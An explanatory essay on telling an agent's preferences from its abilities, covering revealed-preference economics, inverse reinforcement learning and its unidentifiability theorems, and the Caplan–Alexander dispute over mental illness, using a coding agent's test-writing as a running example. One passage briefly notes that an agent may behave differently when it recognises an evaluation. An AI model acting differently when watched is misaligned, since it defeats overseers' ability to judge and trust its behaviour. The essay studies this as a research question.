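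When the developer received a patch without tests, the three possible outcomes were the patch with tests, the patch alone, and no patch. If the agent could have delivered at least two of these, the patch alone can't be its least preferred outcome. That rules out two of the six possible rankings, whereas knowing that all three were available would rule out four.

For a population in which everyone's menu contains at least k of the n options, the method checks each candidate distribution of preferences against every group of options. The share of people who chose something in the group can't exceed the share who, under the candidate distribution, have something in the group among their n − k + 1 best options. Barseghyan and colleagues prove that the distributions that pass are exactly those that could have produced the data with some pattern of menus. The menus may depend on preferences in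 any way, so the result covers agents that become good at what they like doing.

They applied this to the car insurance choices of more than 100,000 US households. Each household chose a deductible, the part of a claim that it pays itself. They assumed that households maximise expected utility, that each has a constant level of risk aversion, and that each considered at least three deductibles. A household that pays a lot extra for a low deductible seems very averse to risk if it considered every deductible, but less so if it overlooked a better one. The lowest levels of risk aversion that fitted the data were well below the estimates from standard models, which assume that households consider every deductible. For at least 80% of households, the model could explain the choice only if the household had not considered every deductible.

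The results are informative because a single number, risk aversion, determines how each household ranks all the deductibles. An observer with no such formula for a coding agent's preferences would learn much less. If each agent has at least two of three types of patch available and 30% choose the tested patch, the observer learns only that at most 70% of agents rank it last.

### Models of random availability

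Other economists assume more about how menus form. Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, model a chooser with one fixed ranking who considers each option with its own probability, independently of the others, and picks the best of those considered. Their model is about attention, but the same formula applies if the probability is the chance that an agent is able to carry out the option. Option x is chosen with probability

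γ(x) × the product of (1 − γ(y)) over every option y better than x,

where γ is the probability that an option is available. If nothing is available, the chooser takes none of the options.

We can infer how an agent ranks its options because removing an option it prefers to x makes it choose x more often, while removing one it likes less than x has no effect. Suppose a coding agent returns a tested patch 30% of the time, a plain one 56% and nothing 14%. When the developer forbids tests, plain patches rise to 80%. When the developer forbids plain patches, tested ones stay at 30%. The agent therefore prefers the tested patch, and can write one 30% of the time. It can write a plain patch 80% of the time, but returns one only in the 70% of cases where it can't write a tested one, which gives the observed 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%.

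This model assumes that all agents share one ranking, so any difference in what they do must come from what is available to them. In the earlier example, every agent could write a plain patch and 30% returned tests. If the agents preferred the plain patch, none would have returned tests. They must therefore all prefer the tested patch, and only 30% can write one.

Independence is also doubtful for skills, since an agent that can write a formal proof can probably write tests too. Brady and Rehbeck (2016), in *Menu-Dependent Stochastic Feasibility*, allow the availability of different options to be correlated. They keep the single ranking and assign a probability to each possible feasible set. When the menu shrinks, the model rescales the probabilities of the sets that still fit within it to add up to 1. Comparing how often the chooser takes nothing from each menu gives the relative probability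 of every set. This requires choice frequencies from every possible menu. An experimenter can collect these by forbidding different options, but ordinary records seldom contain them.

*Inferring Cognitive Heterogeneity from Aggregate Choices* (Dardanoni, Manzini and colleagues, 2019) infers people's ranking and capacities from their choices in only one menu. It assumes that people share a ranking but differ in capacity, which is the number of options they can consider, and that they are equally likely to consider any set of a given size. Suppose the shares of people choosing three options are 60%, 30% and 10%. The more popular options must be better, because people choose the best option they consider. Only people with a capacity of one choose the worst option, and a third of them do, so its 10% share means that 30% of people have a capacity of one. The general formula gives 60% with a capacity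 of two and 10% with a capacity of three.

Equal likelihood is a poor assumption for skill because a weak agent that can write only one kind of patch can nearly always write only the plain kind. Under the model, the popularity of plain patches would count as evidence that agents prefer them.

Dardanoni and colleagues also show that if preferences vary in an unknown way, choice shares between two options can't separate preferences from capacity. Suppose 30% choose b. Everyone might have a capacity of two, with 30% preferring b. Or everyone might prefer a, but 60% have a capacity of one and half the time consider only b, so they choose it. The share who prefer b could therefore be zero, below the 30% minimum in the coding example, because here some people who choose b don't have option a available.

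### Repeated choices by the same agent

Observing several choices from each agent provides information that the overall share of agents choosing each option leaves out. Aguiar and Kashaev (2019), in *Discrete Choice and Welfare Analysis with Unobserved Choice Sets*, assume that people's menus are nested, meaning that of any two, one contains the other. For example, someone with a car can reach every restaurant someone on foot can, and more. Skill levels would fit this assumption if a more skilled agent could do everything a less skilled one could.

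They also assume that each person's menu stays the same over at least three choices, that preferences don't depend on the menu, and that preferences vary independently from one choice to the next. Under these assumptions, the joint record of choices generally identifies how common each menu is and how often people choose each option from it.

In the example with 30% tested patches, two choices per agent are enough to work out how many agents can write tests, because every agent can write a plain patch. If a share m of agents can write tests, and each of them returns tests with probability p each time, the share of all agents that return tests both times is mp². Dividing this by mp, which is 0.3, gives p. If 15% of agents return tests twice, p is 0.5 and 60% of agents can write them. If 9% do, p is 0.3 and all agents can.

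The calculation depends on the assumption that preferences vary independently. Suppose every agent can write tests, but 30% always want to and the rest never do. Then 30% will return tests both times, and the calculation will give p = 1 and m = 0.3, wrongly implying that the other 70% are unable to write them. The method treats any lasting difference between agents as a difference in their menus, so it is unsuitable for finding out whether an agent has a stable goal.

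Dardanoni, Manzini and colleagues (2023) show in *Mixture Choice Data* that suitable data on a group's joint choices from several menus can identify preferences and other aspects of cognition together. The observer has to know which choices came from the same agent.

### School admissions, where records show the feasible set

In some school systems, a researcher can reconstruct each applicant's feasible set from official records. Fack, Grenet and He (2019), in *Beyond Truth-Telling*, studied 1,590 students applying to 11 academic-track high schools in southern Paris. A central algorithm assigned places using students' ranked lists of schools and their priority scores, which were based on grades and gave priority to students from low-income families. A full school's cutoff was the lowest priority score among the students it admitted, and the school was feasible for any student who scored at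 or above that cutoff.

Suppose school A has a cutoff of 80, school B has a cutoff of 60, and school C has spare places. A student with a score of 70 who attends B could also have attended C, so the choice suggests that the student prefers B to C, but it gives no evidence about how the student ranks A. If a student with a score of 85 attends B, the choice suggests that the student prefers B to both A and C.

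The submitted lists are less reliable. A student with a score of 70 may leave A off the list because applying seems pointless, and a researcher who assumed the list was truthful would conclude that the student didn't like A. Fack and colleagues instead assume that each student ends up at their favourite feasible school. Their statistical tests favoured this assumption over truthful lists, though the tests depend on the rest of their model being correct. The assumption also led to better predictions of students' preferences and where they would be admitted.

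To estimate preferences from these menus, they assume that students' scores are unrelated to their unobserved tastes after controlling for recorded characteristics. The menus themselves follow directly from the scores and cutoffs, without this assumption. A coding agent's benchmark score can't determine its menu in the same way unless tasks have a common order of difficulty and each agent succeeds at every task up to its own level and fails at every task above it. Otherwise, two agents with the same score may be able to write tests for different pieces of code.

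## What choices reveal when the agent may also plan badly

Suppose a coding agent always adds tests to new features and never adds them to bug fixes. If it could have done otherwise and always does what it likes best, it likes adding tests to features at least as much as leaving them out, and likes leaving them out of bug fixes at least as much as adding them. But an agent that wants tests on both might behave the same way if it plans bug fixes badly and runs out of time before it gets to the tests.

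The inferences so far have mostly assumed that the agent takes the best option open to it. Without that assumption, or another in its place, the agent's behaviour is consistent with any goal, even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

### Inferring a reward function from behaviour

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced *inverse reinforcement learning*, machine learning's version of revealed preference, in 2000. An observer watches an agent's behavior and infers its reward function. Ordinary reinforcement learning does the reverse, starting with a reward function and looking for a policy that earns as much reward as possible. The observer usually knows the possible states and actions, the probability of each next state, and the discount rate, which makes later rewards count for less.

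Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare inverse reinforcement learning with the methods economists use to model sequences of choices. Both assume that people maximise expected reward, and in both, many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. The largest application they know of estimated route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

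Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change what the agent should do. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove exactly which changes to the rewards preserve the ranking of all policies. The ranking stays the same if an observer rescales the rewards, adds a bonus that the agent receives on entering a state and gives back on leaving it, or moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average.

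*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes an agent that always takes a shortest path through a maze to square x. The agent may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from square y and pass through y whenever that doesn't lengthen the trip. This ambiguity matters because the two agents act alike in this maze but would act differently in others. A reward of zero everywhere also fits, since an agent that is indifferent to every outcome could make any choices.

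### Any goal fits any behaviour

These ambiguities arise even when the agent plans perfectly. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) studies the case where the observer doesn't know how well the agent plans.

The agent has two unknown parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function R assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each combination of state and action. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all the agent's rationality, errors and biases. A planner and a reward function are *compatible* with a policy π if p(R) = π. The observer already knows π and the environment completely, so watching the agent for longer can't help.

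Their first theorem has two parts:

- For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.
- For every planner p and every policy π that p can produce, there is a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

The first part holds because the planner that returns π for every reward function returns π for R. The second part follows from the definition of "p can produce π".

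So for any goal, the observer can find a planner that would produce the agent's behaviour when given that goal. The planner in the proof is odd, but it fits the behaviour perfectly, so the observer can't rule it out without making an assumption about planners.

### A maximiser, a minimiser and an indifferent agent

The coding agent's policy is to add tests to features but not to bug fixes. Here are three agents with that policy and the rewards each gets.

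| | Feature with tests | Feature without tests | Bug fix with tests | Bug fix without tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Minimiser | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Indifferent agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The maximiser and the minimiser choose the same action on each job because it has the higher reward under the maximiser's reward function and the lower reward under the minimiser's. The indifferent agent follows a fixed rule and gets no reward for it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that every policy has three such explanations, which they call degenerate. The maximiser's reward function gives 1 for doing what the agent does and 0 for anything else.

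More natural explanations have opposites too. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that does with each reward function what p would do with its negative, so −p(R) = p(−R). If (p, R) explains the policy, so does (−p, −R), because the two minus signs cancel. The same policy therefore fits both an agent that wants tests on every job but can't manage them on bug fixes and an agent that hates tests but tries to get as many as possible and fails on bug fixes.

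The difference matters to anyone who acts on the inferred goal. Armstrong and Mindermann have in mind a machine that learns what a person wants and then tries to provide it. The machine's *regret* is the reward it loses by following its own policy instead of the best one. Using an earlier theorem about agents that observe corrupted rewards, they show that for any policy π the machine might follow,

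max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R).

Some reward function makes the machine's regret at least half as large as the worst regret possible under any policy and reward function. The machine can't rule out that reward function, because every reward function is compatible with the person's behaviour.

For a single job with two options, the worst possible regret is 2, which occurs when the machine picks an option worth −1 and the other is worth 1. A machine that always adds tests could incur this regret. Choosing by coin toss limits the expected regret to 1, and no policy can guarantee less.

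### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. Their argument runs:

1. Anyone who has a compatible planner and reward function can get the policy by applying one to the other. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy.
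2. Anyone who has the policy can build each degenerate pair with a few extra lines of code. So the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest possible.
3. Turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) takes only two changes of sign. So the pair with the opposite goal is about as simple as the true one.
4. The true pair is probably more complex than the degenerate ones, because it also specifies how far each of the agent's choices falls short of what it wants.

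The number of extra lines depends on the programming language. A language could be designed so that the symbol 0 stands for the true planner and reward function, while every other pair needs an enormous program. Complexities in two languages differ by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between them, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to languages in which the operations they use, such as changing a sign or wrapping a policy in a planner, add at most a small amount to a program's length. Ordinary programming languages seem to qualify, though there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

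The fourth step is the weakest, and the paper presents it as a conjecture. Its evidence is that human biases are intricate, that people disagree about what counts as irrational, and that nobody has found a simple rule for inferring goals from behaviour. This suggests that the true pair is complex, but the argument requires it to be more complex than the degenerate pairs. The shortest program for the policy might work by running the true planner on the true reward function. A degenerate pair would then contain the true pair plus a few extra lines, and a preference for simplicity would slightly favour the true pair. That may be unlikely for people, but it is plausible for a chess program, because it would be hard to describe the program's moves more briefly than by giving its search procedure and its scoring of positions.

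The opposite goal remains a problem even then. If the true pair were 10 bits shorter than its opposite, a standard simplicity rule would make it about 1,000 times more probable. But which pair is shorter may depend on whether the programming language has a shorter command for finding the largest number or the smallest, which has nothing to do with the agent. Counting running time as well as length doesn't rule out the indifferent planner, which takes barely longer to run than the policy.

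Reading the agent's program may help more. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a strong hand at poker, but Bob is playing as if his is stronger, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confidence that he will win. These goals are opposites here, but either would lead her to call. Her program would show whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner, provided that a variable labelled "chance of winning" represents that. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) takes a related approach, judging an agent's behaviour against its internal beliefs as well as the facts. Examining the agent's internals addresses the theorem because it uses evidence beyond the policy, but it requires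 an assumption about what the internal parts mean.

### Feasible sets as planners

One kind of planner returns the policy with the highest expected reward under R from C, the set of policies the agent has the skill to carry out. Different sets give different planners, and the same behaviour reveals different things about R under each.

Let f be the reward the coding agent gains by adding tests to a feature, and b the reward it gains by adding them to a bug fix. Either may be negative.

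| Policies the agent can carry out | What testing only features reveals |
|---|---|
| All four combinations | f is at least 0 and b is at most 0 |
| Test only features, or test nothing | f is at least 0 |
| Test only features, or test everything | b is at most 0 |
| Test only features | Nothing |

In the last row, the agent has only one option, so it follows the same policy for every reward function and is therefore an indifferent planner. The theorem thus holds even if the observer is certain that the agent does the best its abilities allow.

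The observer has still gained something, because anyone who claims the agent has a strange goal must now also claim that it couldn't have acted differently, and other evidence can contradict that second claim.

One source of such evidence is to assign the agent several goals and require the same set to explain what it does under all of them. Suppose the observer tells the coding agent that each test is worth 1 point, and it tests only features. Then the observer says that each test costs 1 point, and it writes none. For one feature and one bug fix, the scores are:

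| | Test only features | Test nothing | Test everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each test earns 1 point | 1, chosen | 0 | 2 |
| Each test costs 1 point | −1 | 0, chosen | −2 |

The agent changed its behaviour, so its set contains at least two policies. Under each assigned goal, it scored higher than its other policy would have, whereas a minimiser would have scored lower. Its set can't include testing everything, because that would have scored 2 under the first goal. If the agent tests only features when left to itself, the observer can now conclude that f is at least 0, because the agent could also have tested nothing. The value of b is still unknown.

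In general, let πᵢ be the agent's policy under assigned goal i, and Vᵢ(π) the score of any policy π under that goal. Some fixed set explains all the behaviour exactly when

Vᵢ(πᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(πⱼ) for every pair of goals i and j.

If this holds, the observed policies themselves form a feasible set that is consistent with the agent's choices. If it fails, the agent did worse on some goal than it would have done with a policy it had already shown it could carry out. This is like a revealed preference test in which the observer knows the goals and tries to learn the feasible set.

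The method addresses the theorem with new data, but it needs the agent to pursue the goals it receives. Suppose the agent takes the extra point for each test seriously but also has a dislike of testing bug fixes worth 2 points. It will leave those tests out even if it can write them, and the observer will mistake unwillingness for inability. The agent's skill must also stay the same from one goal to the next, so an instruction that hints at how to write the tests would spoil the comparison. Finally, the agent must not act differently because someone is testing it. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes behaviour doesn't depend on how the observer collects the data, and that this fails for an agent that recognises evaluations. (*Measuring a language model's skill and then its use of that skill* describes how researchers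 have assigned goals in practice.)

### Learning the planner from known goals

A student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and hands it in late. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to show how an observer who knows about a bias can correct for it. People often underestimate how long work will take, so the student probably wanted to finish on time. An observer who attributed the lateness to a preference for short-term rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night.

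Shah and colleagues tried to learn such biases from data. They simulated agents moving around a grid, including overconfident ones that underestimated the risk of slipping and short-sighted ones that noticed only nearby rewards. They trained a neural network to imitate an agent's planning on tasks with known rewards, then used the network to infer the rewards in other tasks.

This addresses part of the theorem, because behaviour under a known reward function can show whether the agent is pursuing or avoiding that reward. But we can't infer how a planner handles one reward function from how it handles another unless planners are regular in some way. Shah and colleagues assume that the agent plans the same way in similar environments and that its method is fairly simple. They point out that people may have different biases in different kinds of task. Similarly, a coding agent that plans features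 well may plan bug fixes badly.

That assumption alone would not be enough. When no rewards are known, an agent that always maximises R looks the same as one that always minimises −R. In this case, Shah and colleagues assume that the agent is close to optimal, so the theorem does not apply.

Learning the planner could give better inferences than assuming the wrong one, but the neural network's own inaccuracy outweighed this gain. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the agent did better.

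### Assuming a planner

Armstrong and Mindermann themselves reply that observers need *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about planners or reward functions that no amount of observation can supply. People must already share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about what others want and where others go wrong.

The most common assumption is *Boltzmann rationality*, under which the probability of action a in state s is proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)). Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards, and β is a positive number that is larger for more reliable agents. Better actions are always more likely, which rules out both the minimiser and the indifferent agent. The formula allows for occasional slips, but if an agent wants to include tests with its bug fixes and forgets them nine times out of ten, the observer will conclude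 that it prefers to leave them out.

A more detailed assumption about how the agent plans can explain repeated failure. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent that searches for a plan until it uses up a limited budget, carries out the most promising partial plan, and then plans again. In one puzzle, an agent uses its only key on a door that brings it closer to a blue gem, and gets stuck because it should have collected two more keys first. The method still infers that the agent wanted the blue gem, since an agent with a small search budget could easily make that mistake. The budget acts as a skill limit, and the observer knows its form in advance.

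Mistakes can even reveal more about preferences than good planning would. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), an agent stands near a hole, with rewards in two directions. A rational agent moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so its choice doesn't show which it prefers. An overoptimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. The observer has to know about the optimism to interpret the choice, so this example also avoids the theorem by assuming knowledge of how the agent plans.

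### Changing the environment

Amin and Singh resolve the ambiguity about squares x and y by observing the agent in several environments. If the observer can design these freely, a simple procedure recovers the reward of every state, up to a choice of units:

1. Let the agent choose between pairs of states, and keep comparing the winners until one is left. This is the best state. Find the worst in the same way.
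2. For every other state, let the agent either stay there or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α.
3. Adjust α until the agent is indifferent. On a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best, the state's reward is 1 − α.

Each environment can test many states at once, so about 20 environments are enough to estimate the rewards of 100 states to within 0.01. A single environment can leave large errors. In simulated mazes with rewards from 0 to 10, the best of many methods limited to one maze still misjudged the reward of at least one square by more than 5 on average.

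The procedure avoids the theorem because it assumes that the agent acts optimally in every environment. Without that assumption, the agent's choices couldn't distinguish a maximiser of R from a minimiser of −R, since both would choose the same way in every environment. Limited skill can also lead to wrong conclusions about preferences. In one of Amin and Singh's mazes, the agent heads for y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11, and they conclude that it prefers y at those distances. An agent that can't find routes longer than ten steps would do the same even if it valued x far more.

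### When the assumed planner is wrong

Skalse and Abate ask which wrong assumptions about how an agent plans still lead to the right reward function. They count an inferred reward function as right if it has the same optimal policies as the true one.

If an observer assumes that the agent plans perfectly, any difference between the assumed planner and the real one can lead the observer to infer the wrong preferences. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality still infers the right ones if the agent takes every action sometimes and the best action most often, even if the exact probabilities don't fit the formula. This holds for an agent that skips tests by mistake on a minority of jobs, but not for one that usually skips them by mistake.

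Under any of the standard models, an observer who assumes the wrong discount rate can infer the wrong preferences. Suppose an agent multiplies rewards by 0.9 for each step of delay, and its reward is 5 for either a quick patch now or a tested patch one step later. The tested patch is worth 4.5 to it now, so it usually delivers the quick one. An observer who thinks the agent multiplies by 0.5 could explain exactly the same behaviour with a reward of 9 for the tested patch, since half of 9 is also 4.5. At the true rate, a reward of 9 one step later is worth 8.1 now, so maximizing the inferred reward would mean choosing the tested patch, which the agent likes less.

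The models are equally sensitive to the probabilities of what follows each action. For an agent with imperfect skill, these include its chance of success, so an observer who misjudges its skill also has the wrong model of the environment. These results demand an exact match of optimal policies, so they don't show how much harm small errors do. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that very mild mistakes about the planner can cause very large errors in the inferred reward function. Neither paper solves the problem the theorem raises, but both show how much the inference depends on the assumption an observer uses to avoid it.

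### Prediction when the goal is known

Even if an observer knows an agent's goal and knows that it plans perfectly, they can't always predict what it will do somewhere new, because its choice also depends on what it believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and has correctly learned how well each works in its training environment. Some new patients also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a level that 40% of the training patients had. The AI might believe that treatment 1 will succeed for 80% of these patients and treatment 0 for 20%, or that treatment 1 will succeed for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. Both beliefs are consistent with the training data, so the observer can't tell which treatment the AI will choose.

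Bellot and colleagues calculate how far such beliefs can vary. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the AI may expect treatment 1 to be anywhere from 0.4 worse to 0.8 better than treatment 0. Without the training data, the range would run from 1 worse to 1 better. In other cases the range excludes zero, so the observer can be sure the AI will reject one of the options.

The bounds widen under weaker assumptions about the agent. If the agent notices only differences above some threshold, the observer can rule out an option only when another beats it by more than that threshold. If the AI pursues its own measure of health, and that measure also indicates health at least 90% of the time when the observed one does, the range widens to between 0.64 worse and 0.82 better. With no assumption about how the two measures are related, the range returns to the full −1 to 1. These bounds therefore avoid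 the theorem by assuming near-optimal planning and a link between the goal the observer can measure and the goal the agent pursues.

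## Whether incentives can separate cannot from will not

Under one proposal, an option is feasible for an agent if a strong enough incentive would make the agent take it. For example, a developer who doubts that a coding agent can write tests might give it a stronger incentive to write them. If the agent then writes them, it seems that it could have done so before and chose not to. An observer could apply this rule without knowing how the agent works.

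The clearest statement of the proposal comes from a dispute about psychiatry. The economist Caplan (2006), in *The Economics of Szasz*, uses it to argue that most mental illnesses are extreme preferences. He was building on the psychiatrist Thomas Szasz, who called mental illness a "myth" because he thought a diagnosis expresses an ethical judgement about someone's behaviour. The dispute is partly about which conditions should be called illnesses, but much of it is about whether people who have them could act differently.

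### Caplan's argument

In outline, the argument runs:

1. Consumer theory explains what people do by their preferences and their constraints.
2. Physical diseases tighten the constraints. Flu lowers the speed at which a person can walk, and paralysis of the legs reduces the distance to zero.
3. If changing only a person's incentives changes their behaviour, they could have acted differently all along and preferred not to.
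4. Most people with mental disorders change their behaviour when their incentives change.
5. So most mental disorders are preferences, not constraints.

Caplan calls the third step the "gun-to-the-head test". If an alcoholic stops drinking when threatened with a gun, he was already able to stay sober. The same threat could not make a paralysed man walk, and Caplan expects it would also fail with Alzheimer's disease. He accepts that genuine hallucinations are constraints because people can't choose what they see.

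The evidence for the fourth step comes from much milder incentives. Users of hard drugs buy less when the price rises. In *contingency management*, which pays people to stay off drugs or alcohol, a high percentage of heavy users stop for moderate payments. Some psychiatric hospitals run *token economies*, where patients earn tokens for good behaviour and exchange them for snacks, magazines or permission to walk in the grounds. These schemes improve hygiene and reduce violence, and they can also make patients talk less about their delusions. Caplan also cites John Nash, the mathematician diagnosed with paranoid schizophrenia, who wrote that he would renounce his delusional ideas after long enough in hospital.

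Caplan then redescribes the disorders as tastes. In his account, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) is a strong dislike of work combined with a love of variety. Its symptoms include forgetfulness, but Caplan remarks that nobody accuses a boy with ADHD of forgetting to play video games.

Caplan is more cautious about people who don't respond. If threatening someone with a gun doesn't change their behaviour, it is "highly likely (though not necessarily true)" that they couldn't change it. The exception is a person who would rather die than act differently. Socrates, for example, died for his beliefs with his powers of reasoning intact.

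### Illnesses that respond to threats

In *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness* (2015), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander objects that the distinction doesn't separate mental from physical illness. He describes two people who call in sick, can't concentrate and lie in bed. Alice has a diagnosis of ADHD and depression. Bob is an executive who normally works 14-hour days and trains for a marathon, but this week he has flu. Under Caplan's theory, Alice's behavior reflects a preference and Bob's a constraint, even though they behave the same way.

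In a 2020 reply, Caplan says that flu reduces both ability and desire. A person with flu can bench-press less weight, which Caplan has checked, and is also less keen to lift anything. Someone who is sick of their job loses only the desire to work.

Alexander (2020), in *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych*, answers that nobody with flu minds being worse at the bench press, and that people could often suppress the symptoms that do bother them if threatened with a gun. Someone with shingles, a viral infection that can cause terrible itching, would stop scratching. Someone with a migraine would leave their dark room and sit through loud music. If the test is right, shingles is a preference for scratching and migraine is a preference for the dark. Caplan could reply that the real symptom is the pain, which no threat can stop. But a threat can't stop anxiety either, so mental disorders would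 then involve constraints too.

Alexander thinks Caplan's theory needs a kind of behaviourism, on which only outward behaviour counts. In *Mental Illness and Behaviorism*, Caplan replies to another critic that the real behaviourists are people who can't imagine that anyone does strange things because they genuinely want to.

Part of the disagreement disappears once the options are described in full. Caplan is right that the threat shows a person with a migraine can go to a party in pain, and Alexander is right that the person still can't go without pain. An observer who listed only "party" and "dark room" as the options would wrongly conclude that people with migraines dislike parties.

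### What a threat adds

Many people would rather not have the preferences they act on. In *The Depression Preference*, Caplan compares them to people whose genes make them dislike coriander. These people didn't choose the dislike, but they can eat coriander and prefer not to. Many alcoholics would press a button to remove their craving. That wish is a *meta-preference*, a preference about what to prefer. Caplan says they still prefer to drink, given the craving.

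Alexander calls the preferences people endorse "goals" and the ones they would rather be without "urges", and uses invented numbers to show how the two compete. A mother's goal of going to her child's wedding has a strength of 100, and a migraine gives her an urge of strength 200 to stay in her room. She would go if a death threat added 9,999 to the side of going, but without one the urge outweighs the goal, so she stays in her room and is miserable.

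Caplan could accept all of these numbers, since in consumer theory people also act on whichever preference is stronger. But any reward worth more than 100 would have got the mother to the wedding. It would also have persuaded a healthy guest who preferred to stay at home by the same margin. The reward needed to change someone's behaviour therefore shows how far the reasons against acting outweigh the reasons for it, but not whether the cause is difficulty or dislike.

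In another of Alexander's examples, a man's urge to drink has a strength of 200 and his wish to stay sober has a strength of 100. His boss's threat to fire him adds 20 to the wish, which would not be enough by itself. But he also takes a drug that reduces the urge by 20. Alcoholics Anonymous, a book on self-control, and a $20,000 deposit that he loses if he drinks each add 20 to the wish, and therapy adds 10. The wish is now stronger than the urge, by 190 to 180. An observer who had tried only the boss's threat might have concluded that he was unable to stop.

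### Where difficult becomes impossible

Alexander (2023), in *Sure, Whatever, Let's Try Another Contra Caplan On Mental Illness*, argues that there is no sharp line between preferences and constraints. In his example, a runner who usually stops after 5 km runs another kilometre because a demon threatens to kill him if he doesn't. The demon repeats the threat, and he runs one more, in extreme pain. When the demon also threatens his family and offers him a million dollars, he runs another 100 metres and collapses. If inability means that no incentive can change what he does, then he merely preferred not to run 7.1 km but was unable to run 7.2 km. Alexander thinks that both distances were hard for the same reason, and that the second was just hard enough that no incentive could make him run it.

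Caplan had already answered a more general form of this complaint in 2020. He grants that some cases are hard to classify but considers them few, and he notes that economists use the same distinction between preferences and constraints to explain how people choose careers, houses and religions. He also argues that the two cover every possibility, because anyone who does something either wanted to do it or had to.

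The runner's case doesn't refute that last claim, since he may have an exact limit somewhere between 7.1 and 7.2 km. It does show that an observer's estimate of the limit depends on the largest incentive they try. An observer who offered ten dollars might have put it at 5 km. (*Skill as a fixed limit or as a cost: a test on an X-ray classifier* describes a formal way to tell a limit from a cost.)

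A threat may also change what a person can do. Kevin Corcoran (2023), on the economics site Econlib, points out that Caplan's test tacitly assumes people can always do whatever they can do under extreme duress. His counterexample is mothers who lift cars off their trapped children. If one of these mothers had failed to lift 500 pounds in a gym the week before, Caplan would have to say that she had only preferred not to lift it. Such stories are weak evidence about human strength, but the assumption needs a defence even if they are exaggerated.

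### Incentives that miss their target

An incentive can also change a behaviour other than the one it targets. If someone threatened Alexander with electric shocks for believing that Greenland is in the northern hemisphere, he would say it was in the southern hemisphere but still believe it was in the northern. Patients who stop mentioning their delusions may likewise still have them.

Caplan replies that hiding a delusion shows some grip on reality. If Nash had been unable to doubt that he was a godlike figure, he would have expected to walk out of the hospital whenever he liked, and would have had no reason to impress a psychiatrist. This is a fair point about Nash, who said he had seen himself as such a figure. It works less well for someone who believes the FBI is tapping their phone, because that person could also believe, without contradiction, that psychiatrists decide who goes home.

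Some symptoms don't respond to incentives. Patients with *formal thought disorder* lose track of their sentences or string words together by sound. Alexander has told such patients that he would be more likely to discharge them if they could speak coherently, and they usually couldn't. These trials were informal, but by Caplan's own test they suggest a constraint, provided that the patients understood the offer and wanted to leave.

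Another patient screamed threats at Alexander every day, demanding to go home, even after Alexander explained that this was hurting the patient's case. After two weeks on antipsychotic drugs, the patient stopped screaming threats and thanked Alexander for treating him. He may have been unable to control himself before, or he may not have believed the explanation.

Alexander's most extreme case is a psychotic person who attacks the police, ignores a warning that they will shoot, and dies. Alexander says that if Caplan can call even this a preference, no behaviour could count against the theory. Corcoran makes the same objection, quoting Caplan's statement that a failure to respond "does not imply involuntariness". But Caplan's theory predicts that most people with mental disorders will respond to incentives, and that prediction could have turned out false. The attacker may have thought he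 was invincible, in which case the threat gave him no reason to stop, and we can learn little from his death about whether he could have.

### Resisting once and resisting all year

Sripada (2022), in *Mental Disorders Involve Limits on Control, Not Extreme Preferences*, accepts that a person with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) would stop washing their hands at gunpoint, but denies that this makes the washing a preference. Caplan's test assumes that people always do what they most want to do. Sripada thinks that urges, thoughts and shifts of attention arise on their own and take effect unless the person suppresses them. People can suppress almost any single one, but may not be able to keep suppressing them.

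People with different disorders fail to resist urges, distractions or persistent thoughts for different reasons. Someone with OCD may have hundreds of urges a day. Each is easy to resist, but resisting them all is unpleasant and takes up mental capacity needed for planning and solving problems. Someone with ADHD shuts out most distractions, but some get through because there are so many, and a few lapses can spoil a piece of work. Depressed people tend to trust their gloomy impressions and can't check every thought. They also usually lack the skill to defeat a thought that keeps coming back.

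Holding a gun to someone's head for a minute does not test any of these limits. The person with OCD can resist any single urge, but the policy of resisting every urge for a year may lie outside their skill-limited set.

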